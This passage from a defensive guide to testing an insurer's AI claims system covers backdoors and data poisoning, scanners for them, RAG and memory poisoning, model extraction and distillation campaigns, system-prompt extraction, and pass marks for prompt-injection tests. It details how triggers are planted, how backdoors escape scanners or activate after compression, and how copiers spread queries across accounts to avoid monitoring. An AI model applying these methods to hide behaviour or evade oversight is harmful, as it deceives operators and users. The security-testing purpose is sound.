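The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and an attacker who wants something more complex may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this on an agent with 4 billion parameters that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary piece of text, 92.7% of cases had at least one successful attack in 32 attempts. When it was a rare string that the attacker had to plant where the agent would read it, the figure was 10.5%. The poison made up 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, so it contained about 240 times as much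 text as the 250 documents.

#### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that testing a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone can give a false all-clear. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 similar lists written for other users without the German instruction, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

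Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so training can't tell which of the two goes with German. Clean examples of the same task settle the question in favour of the name. They describe this with a simple model, in which the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

strength = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

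The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then worked on those digits with or without extra clean data. It made the classifier label other digits as 7 only 9.8% of the time without the extra data, but 60.5% of the time when the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4.

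These experiments used small models, and Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned data themselves, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs by accident or in larger systems. Still, the insurer should run its planted-record exercise on the full mix of data it uses in production, and repeat it whenever that mix changes a lot, because doing so takes little effort.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

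Scanning is the main option when the training data is missing, as it is for the public image network. The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years studying how to do this. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters. It is fast, but works best on small models and with a set of known clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

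For the insurer's classifier, trigger inversion could mean searching for a small patch that makes the classifier label almost any photo a total loss. If a tiny patch is enough to produce one damage class but the other classes need a much larger one, the classifier is worth investigating further.

A hit doesn't prove sabotage. Reese and colleagues found that models also develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass. The insurer's classifier might learn that a tow truck in the picture means a total loss. A fraudster could exploit that just as easily as a planted trigger, so the insurer should fix it either way. Replacing the model is safer than trying to remove a backdoor, because no one has yet found a way to remove one completely without damaging the model.

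#### Reconstructing triggers in language models

Microsoft researchers published a scanner for language models in February 2026. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain, it relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the data that poisoned them:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often reproduces pieces of its poisoned training data.
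2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Place each string before ordinary prompts and look for three signs: the model pays little attention to the string while it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. Try the ten most suspicious strings, and flag the model if one of them sharply changes its behaviour.

The scanner can detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate it. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but this is limited evidence of a low false-positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

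Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so the insurer could not use it on the rented language model. It also works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

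Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler method. They put each of about 24,000 words or word pieces into some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. On one model, its first place meant nothing because 97% of random candidates changed the answer. A real search would probably do worse, because the researchers had made sure the trigger was on the list, and a tester also has to know which behaviour to look for. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

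#### Examining parameters and activations

Weight analysis has improved too. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters, and it detected every backdoor in the study. At first it also flagged two of six clean models because their developers had trained them at a different speed. After a correction for the size of the changes, it flagged no clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. A scanner's false alarm rate may therefore not carry over to models trained differently, so the insurer should first test any scanner on clean models similar to its own.

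Other methods monitor the model while it runs. Some record its activations, the numbers inside the network, on trusted inputs and flag inputs that produce unusual ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), such methods reached an AUC above 0.94 for a simple trigger but did worse when the trigger depended on context. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small draft model, which many servers already run to predict the large model's next words. If the large model suddenly rejects most of the predictions, a trigger may be present. The method can fail if the draft model has the same backdoor, and very short answers can cause false alarms.

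### Backdoors that appear after compression

A backdoor can stay inactive until someone compresses the model. Suppose a sticker would trigger the backdoor, but three parameters of 0.4 each, with a combined strength of 1.2, cancel its effect. If compression rounds parameters to whole numbers, all three become 0 and the sticker takes effect. Real compression rounds less crudely, but an attacker who controls training can choose parameters that round in a harmful way.

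*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated an attack of this kind on an image classifier. At 32-bit precision, the model had normal accuracy, about 83%, and was not vulnerable to the trigger. At 8 bits, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applied the idea to GGUF, a common file format for compressed language models.

Shortening the input can have the same effect. Some vision systems drop the less important parts of an image to save time. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that depends on this shortened input, so a tester who gives the model the full image won't detect it.

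The insurer should therefore scan the exact file it runs, at the same precision and with the same input processing. Scanning the publisher's original and then compressing it would leave this gap open, as would later switching from 16 to 8 bits to save money.

### Testing the archive and the memory

An attacker can poison the archive without training a model, simply by adding a false document that the search finds and the assistant relies on. To test for this, the insurer can add invented past cases to a copy of the archive, such as one that lists a €900 bumper repair at €1,900. These cases should not contain instructions, because the prompt-injection tests cover those.

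Suppose the insurer then runs 200 bumper claims. The search returns the false case for 120 of them (60%), and the assistant proposes a payment based on the false price in 60 of those 120 (50%). The attack succeeds in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of claims. The insurer should also run the same claims without the false case, because some proposals may be too high anyway.

The tester has to measure the 50% on claims for which the search actually returned the false case. If the tester pasted the case into all 200 claims, the rate might be higher or lower, because the search tends to return the case for claims that resemble it. Keeping the two rates separate also helps in choosing a fix. Tighter control over what enters the archive is needed if the first rate is high, and a check against the repair-price feed if the second is.

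*Vis-Poison* (2026) reports that searches of 30,000-image stores returned altered images for 57% to 88% of questions, and that the final answer was wrong in roughly 40% to 65% of cases.

The size of the store may affect whether poisoning succeeds. In the PoisonedRAG attack, five false passages per question were enough for high success rates. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in a later reproduction, success fell as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. But *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which follows the original set-up, uses stores of 2.7 and 5.2 million passages, so size alone is unlikely to be a reliable defence. The insurer should test on a full copy of its archive, first with one false case and then with five, because the assistant receives five cases per search.

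*Divide and Doubt* also counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the false claim and leaves out the true one. The insurer could use the same rule, because a handler might notice the conflict if a proposal mentions both €900 and €1,900.

A filter on the archive needs to be tested with unusual but genuine documents. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), a filter treated real examples of rare computer attacks as outliers, which left the system with less useful information. For the insurer, such documents might be claims for vintage cars.

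#### Long-term memory

If the assistant saves notes between conversations, an attack has to get it to save false information, retrieve it later and act on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures these three steps separately. If their success rates are 50%, 60% and 50%, the attack works 15% of the time.

The result of a poisoning test depends heavily on the test questions and the attack text. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), systems recalled false memories for 90% to 95% of later questions on a related subject, but for 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. In one set-up, an optimised text got into the memory of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 nearly every time, while a simple fake review succeeded less than 5% of the time. A tester who tried only the fake review would wrongly conclude that the memory was safe.

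An unrealistic test can also exaggerate the danger. An earlier study reported that over 95% of its false memories were saved, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that that study mostly used idealised conditions. The insurer should start its tests with a memory that already holds ordinary notes.

Finally, the insurer should delete the false documents and run the same claims again. False information can remain in saved summaries, copies of the search index or the assistant's notes. If the false price still appears, the same cleanup would fail after a real attack.

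### Backdoors that no feasible test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company could secretly sell customers a service that tells them how to change a few digits of their application so that the model approves it.

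One attack works on any model. It adds a hidden check that reads small details of the input as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only send inputs and see outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model's output differs from the original's.

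Another method works even against testers who can see all the parameters and the training data. The dishonest trainer uses honest data and the normal training procedure, but tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. The proof covers two simple types of model, not modern networks in general. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) studies the same question for more complex models whose workings the attacker has obscured.

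These results assume that the attacker controls the training itself, that the tester has limited computing power, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The publisher of the public image network could control the training, but the dishonest photo labeller could not.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result that is more encouraging for defenders when attackers can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. If training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training to learn it. The proof assumes that the defender can see the whole model and already has examples with and without the trigger. It does not cover discovering that a backdoor exists, so it would help the insurer mainly after investigators had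 found some fraudulent photos.

The checks above are still worth doing, because most attackers will use something simpler than a hidden digital signature. Against a dishonest trainer, though, the insurer needs defenses that don't depend on detecting the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that a defender can remove some backdoors without finding them, under certain assumptions about the data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training process, including its random numbers, or adding random noise to each input. The noise helps only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. Some further training on clean data may not help, because the group's signature backdoors can survive it.

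The insurer could also train a second classifier from a different publisher's network and send a photo to an assessor whenever the two classifiers disagree. A trigger hidden in one network would be unlikely to work on the other, unless the poison came from the insurer's own training photos. Assuming one photo per claim, if the classifiers disagreed on 8% of ordinary photos, assessors would have to check 800 photos a month.

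## Model-extraction checks

Accuracy tests and drift monitors do not reveal model extraction, because someone can copy a model while every answer it gives is correct. To test for it, the insurer has to try copying the model as an outsider would and measure how good the copy is.

### What an attacker can take

| What the attacker takes | Example in the claims system | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that does the same task | A rival trains its own damage classifier on this one's answers | Task accuracy |
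| A copy that gives the same answers, including the wrong ones | A fraudster wants to try out photos without sending them to the insurer | Fidelity |
| Exact parameters | The numbers inside the classifier | Difference between recovered and true parameters |
| Hidden instructions | The assistant's system prompt | Share of confidential facts recovered |

Task accuracy is the share of the copy's answers that match the ground truth. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree, whether or not they are right.

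Suppose the insurer's classifier and two others, A and B, each label 920 of 1,000 test photos correctly, a task accuracy of 92%. Classifier A learned the task independently and makes unrelated mistakes, so it agrees with the insurer's on only about 850 photos, a fidelity of 85%. Classifier B repeats 65 of the insurer's 80 errors and agrees on 970 photos, a fidelity of 97%. A rival could use either, but a fraudster looking for weak spots in the insurer's classifier needs B. The evasion tests cover how the fraudster would then exploit those weak spots.

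The insurer can run these tests on its own classifier and system prompt. Extracting the rented language model would need the supplier's permission.

### A logistic model with 30 inputs

Suppose the insurer also scores claims for fraud with a logistic model, which multiplies each of 30 inputs by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a probability p. Reversing the conversion gives

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀

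The copier chooses the inputs x and sees p, so only the constant b and the 30 weights are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation, so 31 queries are enough if the equations are independent. The easiest way is to set every input to 0, which gives b, and then set one input at a time to 1. If the probability is 20% with all inputs at 0 and 50% with only the seventh at 1, then b = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 and w₇ = ln(0.5/0.5) − b = 1.39. The copy then agrees with the original on every possible claim.

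Rounding the probability to a whole percent makes this less exact. A displayed 50% fixes the sum to within ±0.02, but a displayed 99% could mean a sum anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3, so the copier would choose inputs that give probabilities near 50%. If the system shows only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", the copier can search for inputs where the answer flips, halving the search interval with each query. Thirty such points determine all the weights up to a common scale. At ten queries per point, that takes about 300 queries, so hiding the probabilities means copying this model takes roughly ten times as many queries, but it doesn't protect the model.

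Neural networks are harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that an attacker cannot, in general, recover a network's exact parameters from its answers, and that even finding an equivalent network can take an infeasible amount of computation. Attackers therefore usually settle for an approximation. Some don't query the model and instead measure electromagnetic signals from the chip that runs it. A test through the app would not cover this kind of attack.

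### The language-model layer recovered in 2024

The last layer of a large language model is simple enough to recover from the model's outputs. It turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand internal numbers, so the scores cannot vary freely. In a model with three internal numbers, every set of scores would be a mixture of the same three patterns, however many tokens there were. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can count the patterns to find the model's width (how many internal numbers it uses). They can then calculate the layer itself, except for a transformation that they cannot determine from the scores.

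In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted information about OpenAI's models with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface showed log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but customers could also raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By combining these features, the researchers could work out the log probabilities of the other tokens. They recovered the last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12 respectively. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that recovering the last layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

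OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding customers from adjusting scores and viewing log probabilities in the same request. They also suggest adding fake dimensions, which made a model of width 768 appear to have a width of 1,024. Hiding log probabilities completely would not have stopped the attack while customers could still adjust scores, although the best method without log probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

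The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. Companies and governments have since reported large extraction campaigns, which collected models' answers rather than their parameters.

### Measuring a copy at a fixed query budget

Suppose the insurer plans a web page where repair shops can upload up to 100 photos a day and immediately see the damage class. Before it opens the page, it can test how easily a shop could copy the classifier:

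1. Collect photos that an outsider could get, and set a budget for queries and money.
2. Send the photos to the staging copy and save only what a repair shop would see.
3. Train a substitute on those answers, starting from the same public image network as the insurer's classifier, since a copier could do so too.
4. Measure the substitute's accuracy and fidelity on new photos.
5. Repeat with other budgets and with more or less detailed outputs.

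The test also needs a substitute trained only on public, labelled photos. Its fidelity shows how much agreement a copier would get without the insurer's answers. The invented results below assume that each photo costs the copier €0.05.

| Queries | Cost | Days with one account | Fidelity: exact scores | Fidelity: scores rounded to 10% | Fidelity: class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
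| 1,000 | €50 | 10 | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| 10,000 | €500 | 100 | 94% | 93% | 90% |
| 100,000 | €5,000 | 1,000 | 97% | 97% | 95% |

These results show that rounding achieves very little. Hiding the scores means the copier must send about ten times as many photos to reach 94% or 95% fidelity. The rate limit matters more, since one account would need almost three years to send 100,000 photos. But a copier with 50 accounts would need only 20 days, so the insurer should repeat the test with several accounts.

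The resources needed to extract a language model depend on the number of tokens as well as the number of queries. Carlini and colleagues report the two separately because customers usually pay by the token, while rate limits usually count requests. Agreement between two long answers is also harder to define, so the tester must decide beforehand whether fidelity means the same wording, the same facts or the same final decision.

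### Testing whether monitoring notices

The insurer can use the same exercise to test its monitoring, provided the staff who watch the alerts don't know about it. The insurer should record how many queries the copier had sent when the first alert came, how good the copy was by then, and how many honest customers the monitor flagged in the same period.

Suppose one test account sends 100 photos a day, and the alert comes on day 60. By then the copier has 6,000 answers and, if the service returns only the class, a copy with about 89% fidelity. Blocking the account at that point would prevent little, because a copy made with 10,000 queries would not be much better. In the same 60 days, the monitor flags 30 of the 2,000 honest repair shops. Only one alert in 31 is real, so automatically blocking every flagged account would mostly hurt honest shops.

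Next, the insurer spreads the 100 daily photos over 20 accounts. This triggers no alert, because five photos a day is normal for a repair shop. OWASP recommends an overall limit in addition to one per user. But if the honest shops send 10,000 photos a day between them, the copier adds only 1%, which would be too little to trigger an overall limit. Finding the copier would require comparing accounts, for example by payment method, upload times or the kinds of photo they send. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling customers' queries in this way raises privacy problems.

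The legitimate traffic in the test should include customers with unusual usage patterns. In its summary of US government advice, Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use without idle periods and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limit as warning signs. A large repair chain that automates its uploads could show both signs on its first day.

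The response to suspected copying also needs testing. The same advice includes secretly altering the answers that suspected copiers get, or sending their requests to a weaker model. A repair shop flagged by mistake would then get worse damage assessments without knowing why. A customer renting a model would see this as the kind of unannounced substitution that endpoint tests are meant to detect. It would be safer for the insurer to ask a flagged shop to verify its identity.

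### The distillation disclosures of 2026

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI restrict how others can use their models' outputs to build competing models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so a per-account limit is a weak defence. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests.

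Anthropic looked for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, and linked accounts by their network addresses, payment methods and timing. It caught MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic's report omits how many honest customers its detectors flagged, so outsiders cannot judge the detectors' accuracy. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that month, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries.

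In September, Anthropic's list of accused labs grew to seven, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies recommend improving detection, subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers, and sharing evidence between companies, since the copiers spread their requests over many services.

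The advisory says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025. That cannot be right, because those two models did not come out until August and September 2025. The error doesn't disprove the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's list for any particular model.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique and accused Washington of a double standard, because US developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models (National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, 2026).

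Sources also disagree about how much the copying helped. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Its report, published as NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, quotes a US official's view that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and considered it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling this would take more than a count of exchanges. It would require comparing models trained with and without the copied answers, like the insurer's comparison with a substitute that never saw its classifier's output.

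Model extraction can also use a small number of answers. In one project Reuters describes, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A monitor tuned to find campaigns of millions of exchanges would probably miss a project of that size.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints can provide evidence that a model was copied, but they don't prevent copying. A text watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves and makes the model choose from the "marked" half slightly more often. A model trained on enough watermarked text may also choose marked tokens more often.

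Suppose the owner tests a suspected copy and accepts a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. Text from an unrelated model should contain about 50% marked tokens. If the copy has inherited only a weak preference for marked tokens and produces 52%, a test on 1,000 tokens would miss it about 97% of the time, and a test on 20,000 tokens would miss it less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, but in real text they are not, so the owner should also measure the false-alarm rate on text from unrelated models. A copier can weaken the watermark by rewording the answers before training on them.

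The insurer's classifier produces no text, but it could have a fingerprint, a secret set of inputs on which its answers are unusual. Suppose the insurer keeps 100 photos that its classifier gets wrong, and finds that independently trained classifiers make the same mistake on 20% of them. If it calls a model a copy when at least 35 mistakes match, it would wrongly flag about 1 in 3,000 independent models. It would miss 13% of copies that still repeat 40% of the mistakes after further training.

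The one-in-3,000 figure is too low if the mistakes are related, as they may be in classifiers built on the same public image network. The insurer should therefore test the fingerprint on such classifiers. Even if there are no false accusations among 30 of them, the true rate could be almost 10%. For language models, Chauvin and colleagues mention fingerprints designed to still match a model after small changes. The owner would have to test how much retraining the fingerprint survives.

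A match also does not show how the resemblance arose. A developer might have trained on watermarked text that other people posted online, without querying the original model. The owner needs access logs or payment records to show who collected the answers.

### Probabilities that help both customers and copiers

Log probabilities let customers check a hosted model cheaply, but they also exposed the last layer of OpenAI's models. The insurer would like its language-model supplier to provide log probabilities, but it has no reason to show repair shops its own classifier's scores.

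A customer's check needs only a few log probabilities for one short prompt. Recovering a layer of the model takes scores for thousands of tokens across many prompts, and is much cheaper if the customer can adjust those scores. A supplier could therefore allow the check but make extraction harder by returning only a few log probabilities, forbidding score adjustments in the same request, and limiting the number of different prompts for which each customer can get log probabilities.

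Withholding log probabilities also does little against distillation, since someone copying a model can train on its text output alone. A supplier that removes them takes away its customers' cheapest check without stopping the kind of copying that companies have reported.

### Recovering the system prompt

The assistant's system prompt may contain rules that would help a fraudster, such as which repair costs the assistant should question. The insurer knows the full text, so it can measure exactly how much of it leaks. It should list the confidential facts, put invented equivalents in the staging copy's prompt, and have testers try to extract these through the chat window.

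Counting the confidential facts revealed is better than comparing the wording of answers with the prompt, because a paraphrase or translation reveals a rule just as well as a quotation. Testers should also combine results across conversations. For example, 50 conversations might each reveal an average of three of the prompt's 20 confidential facts, but 14 in total because different conversations reveal different facts. Testers should also note any invented rules, because a real attacker could not easily tell them from the true ones. If an output filter blocks exact sentences from the prompt, testers should test it with reworded facts and with ordinary questions about the policy that it should not block.

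Attackers may not need to ask a model for its prompt. Chauvin and colleagues cite research that reconstructed prompts from log probabilities. The safest approach is to assume that the prompt will leak and keep secrets out of it. For example, ordinary software can enforce a payment rule without the rule ever being given to the language model.

### Membership inference and training-data recovery

Other confidentiality tests concern the people in the training data. Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular record was in that data. Revealing this can be harmful in itself, for example if everyone in the data has the same rare disease. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on, so a simple method is to guess that a record was in the training data if its loss is below a threshold.

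The insurer can try this on 1,000 training photos and 1,000 similar photos that it kept out of training. Suppose the method flags 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. It misses nearly all the training photos, but 75% of the photos it flags are training photos, compared with 50% if it flagged photos at random. The report should therefore give the share of training photos found at a low false-alarm rate, because an average over all photos could hide a serious leak about a few people.

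In training-data recovery, an attacker tries to obtain the records themselves. The insurer can add invented claims with unique details to a test model's training data, then check whether those details appear in its output. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model, gives a mathematical bound on the success of membership inference and data reconstruction. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model.

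## Acceptance criteria, retesting and the test record

Each test described so far produces a rate or a score. An acceptance criterion is a threshold for deciding whether that result is good enough. The insurer should set it before the test, because a team that first sees the assistant fail 3% of the time will be tempted to conclude that 3% is acceptable.

### Setting a pass mark

For failures that happen by chance, the insurer can calculate a pass mark from the harm that one failure does and how often the situation arises:

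highest acceptable failure rate = tolerable cost per month ÷ (situations per month × cost of one failure)

| Failure (invented figures) | Situations per month | Cost of one failure | Tolerable cost per month | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads an ordinary claim file | 10,000 | €20 | €10,000 | 5% |
| Invents a past case when the archive search times out | 50 | €400 | €400 | 2% |
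| Pays twice when a payment confirmation is lost | 100 | €1,000 | €1,000 | 1% |
| Shows a claimant another customer's medical details | 3,000 | €50,000 | €1,500 | 0.001% |

The last pass mark is too strict to test directly, because that would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The insurer should instead remove other customers' details from the archive and check that they are gone.

The costs in the table are judgements, and a sum in euros is a poor measure of the harm to someone whose medical details leak. People who need a passing result to release the system should not set the tolerable cost.

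### What a clean result means

Suppose the insurer simulates 300 lost confirmations and the system never pays twice. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n clean trials, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n.

Requiring zero failures keeps the test short but rejects many good systems. A longer test that allows a few failures gives the same assurance and rejects fewer of them.

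| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The insurer has to choose a row before testing. If it repeats the 299-trial test until one run has no failures, a system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of passing within ten runs.

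The trials must also be independent and representative. Thirty claim files run ten times each do not count as 300 independent trials. If a random sample of 300 files contains six with Polish letters, and the system passes on all six, this shows only that the failure rate for Polish letters is below about 39%.

An attacker can search for a rare failure that a random sample missed and then repeat it, so a sample with no failures does not put an upper limit on an attacker's success rate. If a test team makes three hundred attacks and all of them fail, the result only shows how often that team's methods work, not how often another attacker's would.

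### Pass marks for attacks

The formula above does not work for attacks because the attacker decides how often the situation arises. Under OWASP's *AI security testing*, a prompt-injection test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers know the attacks, so the likelihood is high wherever outsiders can enter text directly. For indirect injection, the likelihood depends on whether an attacker could get altered content into the system unnoticed. The test may still pass if a successful attack sets off an alert and staff can respond in time.

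For evasion attacks, OWASP recommends that testers search for as long as the assumed attacker would be able and willing to. Its example is an invented system that estimates a horse's age from a photo. The model is secret, and a black-box search finds no attack that is both feasible and harmful. But the assumed attacker is a machine-learning expert with several days to spare, so the tester trains a substitute model on a database of horse photos. One altered photo that fools the substitute also causes a harmful error in the real system, so the system fails the test.

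The insurer's criterion could be that a tester with a claimant's access, five days of preparation and 12 attempts per scenario never gets an automatic payment more than €200 too high. If the tester finds nothing, that shows only that the system withstood that amount of effort. The insurer can check the tester's skill by hiding ten known weaknesses in the staging copy and counting how many the tester finds.

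### When one fix reopens another test

Suppose the insurer adds a detector that stops claims with suspicious letters. It wrongly stops 5% of legitimate claims overall, which meets the pass mark, but it stops 40% of those with Polish letters and only 4.3% of the rest. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, the share of claims with Polish letters that get a correct automatic proposal falls from 60% to 36%. For all claims together, the share falls from 94.3% to 89.8%, which doesn't show how large the drop is for this group.

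| Fix | What it is for | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | Blocks planted instructions | Accuracy by language; handlers' workload |
| Adversarial training | Makes evasion harder | Accuracy on ordinary photos; calibration of confidence scores |
| Stricter archive filter | Keeps out false documents | Accuracy on unusual but genuine claims |
| Automatic retries | Handles tool failures | Double payments; extra chances for an injected instruction to work |
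| Compressed classifier | Saves money | Accuracy; backdoors that compression activates |

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend identifying which other properties a robustness fix may change and measuring them before and after the fix. If the insurer fixes problems one at a time, a later fix may still undo an earlier one. After the last fix, the insurer should freeze the configuration, run all the affected tests on it, and release exactly that version.

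### A chained exercise

An attack can combine several weaknesses that each look minor when tested separately. OWASP suggests an exercise in which testers check whether a planted document can lead to a tool call.

The insurer can run this test in the staging copy. The testers submit 50 invented claims whose documents contain an inflated repair price and an instruction to use it. The claims close and enter the archive through the normal import process. The testers then submit a new claim similar to each archived one and follow what happens.

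| Step | Documents that get this far | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The import process accepts the document | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| The archive search returns it for the new claim | 24 | 60% |
| The assistant proposes the inflated payment | 6 | 25% |
| The automatic price check lets the payment through | 3 | 50% |

The full attack works in 3 of 50 cases, or 6%. If a separate test had shown the price check stopping 90% of inflated payments, multiplying the separate rates would have predicted 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1.2%. The check did worse in the exercise because the planted prices were only moderately inflated. With 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval for the full attack runs from about 2% to 16%, so the insurer can reject the 1.2% prediction but does not know the rate precisely.

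If the import process had blocked all 50 documents, the testers would have needed to place some in the archive by hand to find weaknesses in the later steps. OWASP also recommends bypassing the model and sending forbidden tool calls straight to the software that enforces permissions, a test that any rule existing only in the system prompt will fail.

Another useful chain combines extraction and evasion. The tester copies the classifier through the repair shops' upload page, uses the copy to find photos that mislead it, and submits only the best ones as claims. The insurer's limits on uploads and on claims might each look adequate when tested separately but fail to stop this combined attack.

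### What to retest after a change

Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive, and people would start to avoid retesting. The insurer can decide in advance which tests each kind of change requires.

| Change | Repeat | Usually skip |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the rented language model, or an endpoint alarm | Assistant's accuracy, overall and by group; grading of the judge; tool faults and handovers; prompt injection; archive poisoning; prompt leakage. Collect new reference answers for endpoint checks | Tests of the photo classifier alone |
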